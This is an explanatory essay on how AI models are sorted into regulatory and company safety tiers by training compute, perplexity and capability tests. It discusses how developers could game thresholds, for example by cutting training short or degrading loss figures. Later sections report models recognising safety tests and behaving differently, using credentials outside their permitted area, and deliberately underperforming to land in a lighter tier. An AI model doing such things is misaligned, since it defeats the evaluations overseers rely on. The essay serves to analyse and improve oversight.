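Fable 5's classifiers sort requests, and Anthropic's verification programme sorts customers. Governments and AI companies also sort whole models into tiers, and a developer takes on more duties once its model passes a threshold. The signal is a measured property of the model, usually its training compute or its test results. The developer does most of the measuring and has reasons to prefer a low reading. The model can also influence the results of some tests.

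### Counting operations

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, unless the developer can show otherwise. Developers of such models must notify the European Commission, test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

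California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations used in training. Developers of models above that threshold must publish a report with each new model of that size and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

A common estimate of the count is:

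operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold. Training it on 6 trillion tokens takes 1.08 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. The same model would need nearly 56 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

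A developer could stop training at 5.5 trillion tokens, with a compute count of 9.9 × 10²⁴, and lose very little. This resembles splitting a cash deposit to stay below the reporting threshold, except that the developer breaks no law.

Regulators chose computing power because it is hard to hide. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that training larger models takes scarce chips and energy, which governments can track, and that the amount of computing roughly predicted a model's abilities. A developer can also estimate how much computing a model will need before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

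The weakness is that developers have several ways to make a model more capable without raising the count:

- They can use better data or better algorithms, which get more out of each operation.
- They can let the model reason for longer before it answers. That computing takes place after training, so neither law counts it.
- They can divide the network into parts and use only a few of them for each token. The formula then counts only the parameters in use, which may be a small share of the total.
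- They can train a small model on the answers of a large one, whose own training took most of the computing.

These savings are already large. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If McCandlish's figures cover everything that SB 53 counts, the law would not require Anthropic to publish a new frontier model report for most of them, though Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was trying to stay below the threshold, and the expense of computing is reason enough to use less of it.

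Lawmakers expected some of this. The EU's count of training compute includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, which covers part of what a small model gains from a large one. California's count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main training run. The European Commission can also change its compute threshold, or place a model below the threshold in the higher tier on other grounds, such as test results or the number of business users. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

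The Commission's power to add models below the compute threshold is the most useful of these fixes because it doesn't depend on the compute count. But someone has to notice that a small model is unusually capable, and by then it may have been on sale for months.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a signal based on the results of training instead of the compute used. Language models first go through *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, and both are lower for better models. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

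In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for comparing developers by this measure and published OpenAI's own figures. He expects further transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

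Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

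Perplexity thresholds account for improvements in algorithms, which compute thresholds miss. If a better algorithm gets more out of the same number of operations, the loss falls and the model moves closer to the perplexity limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who argues that perplexity is a better guide than compute alone because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

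Companies divide text into tokens differently, so comparing their models' loss per token takes care. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage of 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If the first company divides the passage into 250 tokens and the second into 320, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.625, and a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second company. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models would look closer to any limit than OpenAI's for this reason. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.2 for both, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment was not hard.

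### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's article on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called the article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's loss figures in return, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

A limit on pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage that follows pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between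 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit would not have reflected most of the company's progress in that period. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, ability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov is unsure about, the cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The estimate also comes from a time when developers could improve both stages, and under a cap they would put more effort into the second.

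Kaplan expects that shift and considers it dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also reports Anthropic's concern that companies could spend a pause finding better ways to train.

The remaining drawback is that a developer can easily make its loss figure worse without making the model weaker. As a crude example, suppose a program takes 5% off every probability the model gives and spreads the total evenly over all possible tokens. The loss rises by about 0.05, since −ln 0.95 = 0.051. A model with a loss of 0.67, which is past the range where Pachocki expects new abilities, would then measure 0.72, short of that range. The model would still rank the possible tokens in the same order, and the developer could undo the change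 afterwards.

Davidmanheim replied to a similar objection that a pretrained model's perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible measures, but conceded that deliberate sabotage would be trivial. Both claims are reasonable. A good score is hard to fake because the model has to predict text it has never seen. But companies under a limit want their models to look worse, and almost any measure of ability is easy to fail on purpose.

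An outside inspector with access to the model could easily catch the 5% trick, but would find it harder to catch subtler methods, such as leaving some material out of pretraining and adding it at a later stage. A limit that companies police themselves would depend on their good faith, and OpenAI has not yet proposed anyone else to police it.

The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests, because Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone and Kaplan would keep loss as one measure. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

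Others would rather limit the research itself. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers a cap on computing and argued that better methods will keep accumulating if a rule restricts only finished models. Such a cap has to define which work counts, and Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to escape it. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They exclude some safety work and product development so that companies can still use computing for those. They accept that the rule will count some harmless work because missing work that speeds up AI would do more damage.

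### Tests that decide the safeguards

AI companies' own safety frameworks mostly rely on tests of what a model can do. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry association, explains that developers name dangerous abilities in advance and connect test results to decisions about training and release. Three examples from 2025 show the pattern:

| Tier | What puts a model in it | What the developer must do |
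|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (biology and chemistry) | It could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Have adequate safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | It could open up entirely new routes to severe harm | Have safeguards during development too |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | It could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction | Block such help and protect the model better against theft |

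These tiers are the reason for the chatbot filters described earlier. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in its ASL-3 tier in May 2025, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology two months later. Each company applied the stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that its model was dangerous enough to need them, though neither had shown that it was.

That was sensible, given how such tests work. A high score establishes that a model can do something, but a low score may mean either that it can't or that the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time. Developers who want to release a model with light safeguards need to show that it lacks an ability, so they depend on low scores, which are weaker evidence.

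In one of the more realistic tests, novices carry out a simulated version of the steps in an attack, some with the model's help and some without. Suppose that in a hypothetical trial, 10 of 50 people succeed without the model and 18 of 50 with it. The difference is 16 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 33, so the model may help a great deal or not at all. A company that treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as a pass would be more likely to pass if it recruited fewer people. If it had to rule out a large effect instead, a small trial would make it less likely to pass.

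Ruling out dangerous abilities has become harder as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that companies justify releases partly by arguing that the risk is below some level, but few tests are still hard enough to support that argument. A near-perfect score establishes only a minimum for a model's ability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, has warned that such evaluations are not on track to play the role that governments and companies expect.

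Developers also influence what outsiders learn from the tests. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with unusually good access to the company. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic gave the plausible reason that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers can't check the reasoning.

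Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about the same access as its internal risk assessors, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The evaluators would track figures such as the share of the company's research done by AI and how the company divides its computing power. This would make misreporting harder, although Anthropic would still choose the evaluators.

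A company can change the response rule too. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to hold models back unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, and moved to regular risk reports. SB 53 requires large developers to publish such changes and justify them within 30 days, but largely lets them decide what the framework contains.

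### Models that recognise a test

Some tests measure how a model behaves instead of what it can do. Testers might give it a task that it can finish only by breaking a rule, and see whether it breaks the rule. A model that recognises the test may behave differently than it would in real use.

In 96% of runs of a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a summary of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also found its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

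A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it. A careful model might raise the question in every unusual situation, including real ones, and the 96% figure can't rule this out without a matching figure for ordinary use. Even a model that is sure it is being tested may behave as usual. To show that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, testers have to compare how the model behaves with and without that recognition.

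In 2025, Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. Recognising tests had apparently been improving its behaviour. This doesn't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone, because a model that has practised on many artificial scenarios may simply have learned to be careful in similar situations. To show deliberate deception, researchers would have to establish that the model behaved well in order to influence the result, which is much harder.

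For someone setting a safety tier, the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use matters more than the motive behind it. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. In one set of tests, the model used files or credentials from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Pogorelec's article on the release reports that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The drop could reflect better behaviour everywhere, better behaviour only when the model suspects a test, or some of each.

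In an invented example, testers run a model through 500 scenarios. In 480 of them (96%), the model considers whether it is being tested. It misbehaves in five of the 500 (1%). If all five are among the 20 runs in which it didn't consider whether it was being tested, it misbehaves in a quarter of such runs. If it then considered the question in only a fifth of its real work, it would misbehave in 20% of that work. But if considering the question doesn't affect its behavior, 1% is about right for its real work too.

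The 20 runs are too few to settle the matter, because even if the model behaved perfectly in all of them, its true rate of misbehaviour in such cases could be as high as about 14%. Those runs may also be unusual in other ways, and a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. As models suspect tests more often, testers have fewer runs without suspicion to learn from.

A model that recognizes a test of its abilities could also do badly on purpose and end up in a tier with lighter safeguards than it should have. Developers can partly check for this by training the model further on the task, which tends to bring out an ability it already has. Doing badly on purpose is also less likely to lower a model's tier if developers choose the higher tier when tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

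Testers can make their scenarios harder to recognise as tests, for instance by removing inconsistencies from fake files and tool responses. They can also rely less on staged tests. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and has AI agents look for misbehaviour. Real work provides the best evidence of how a model behaves at work, but a model that misbehaves there can cause real harm. Testers can also run control evaluations, which test whether the safeguards around a model would hold if it were actively trying to cause harm. The results therefore depend less on whether the model chose to behave well.
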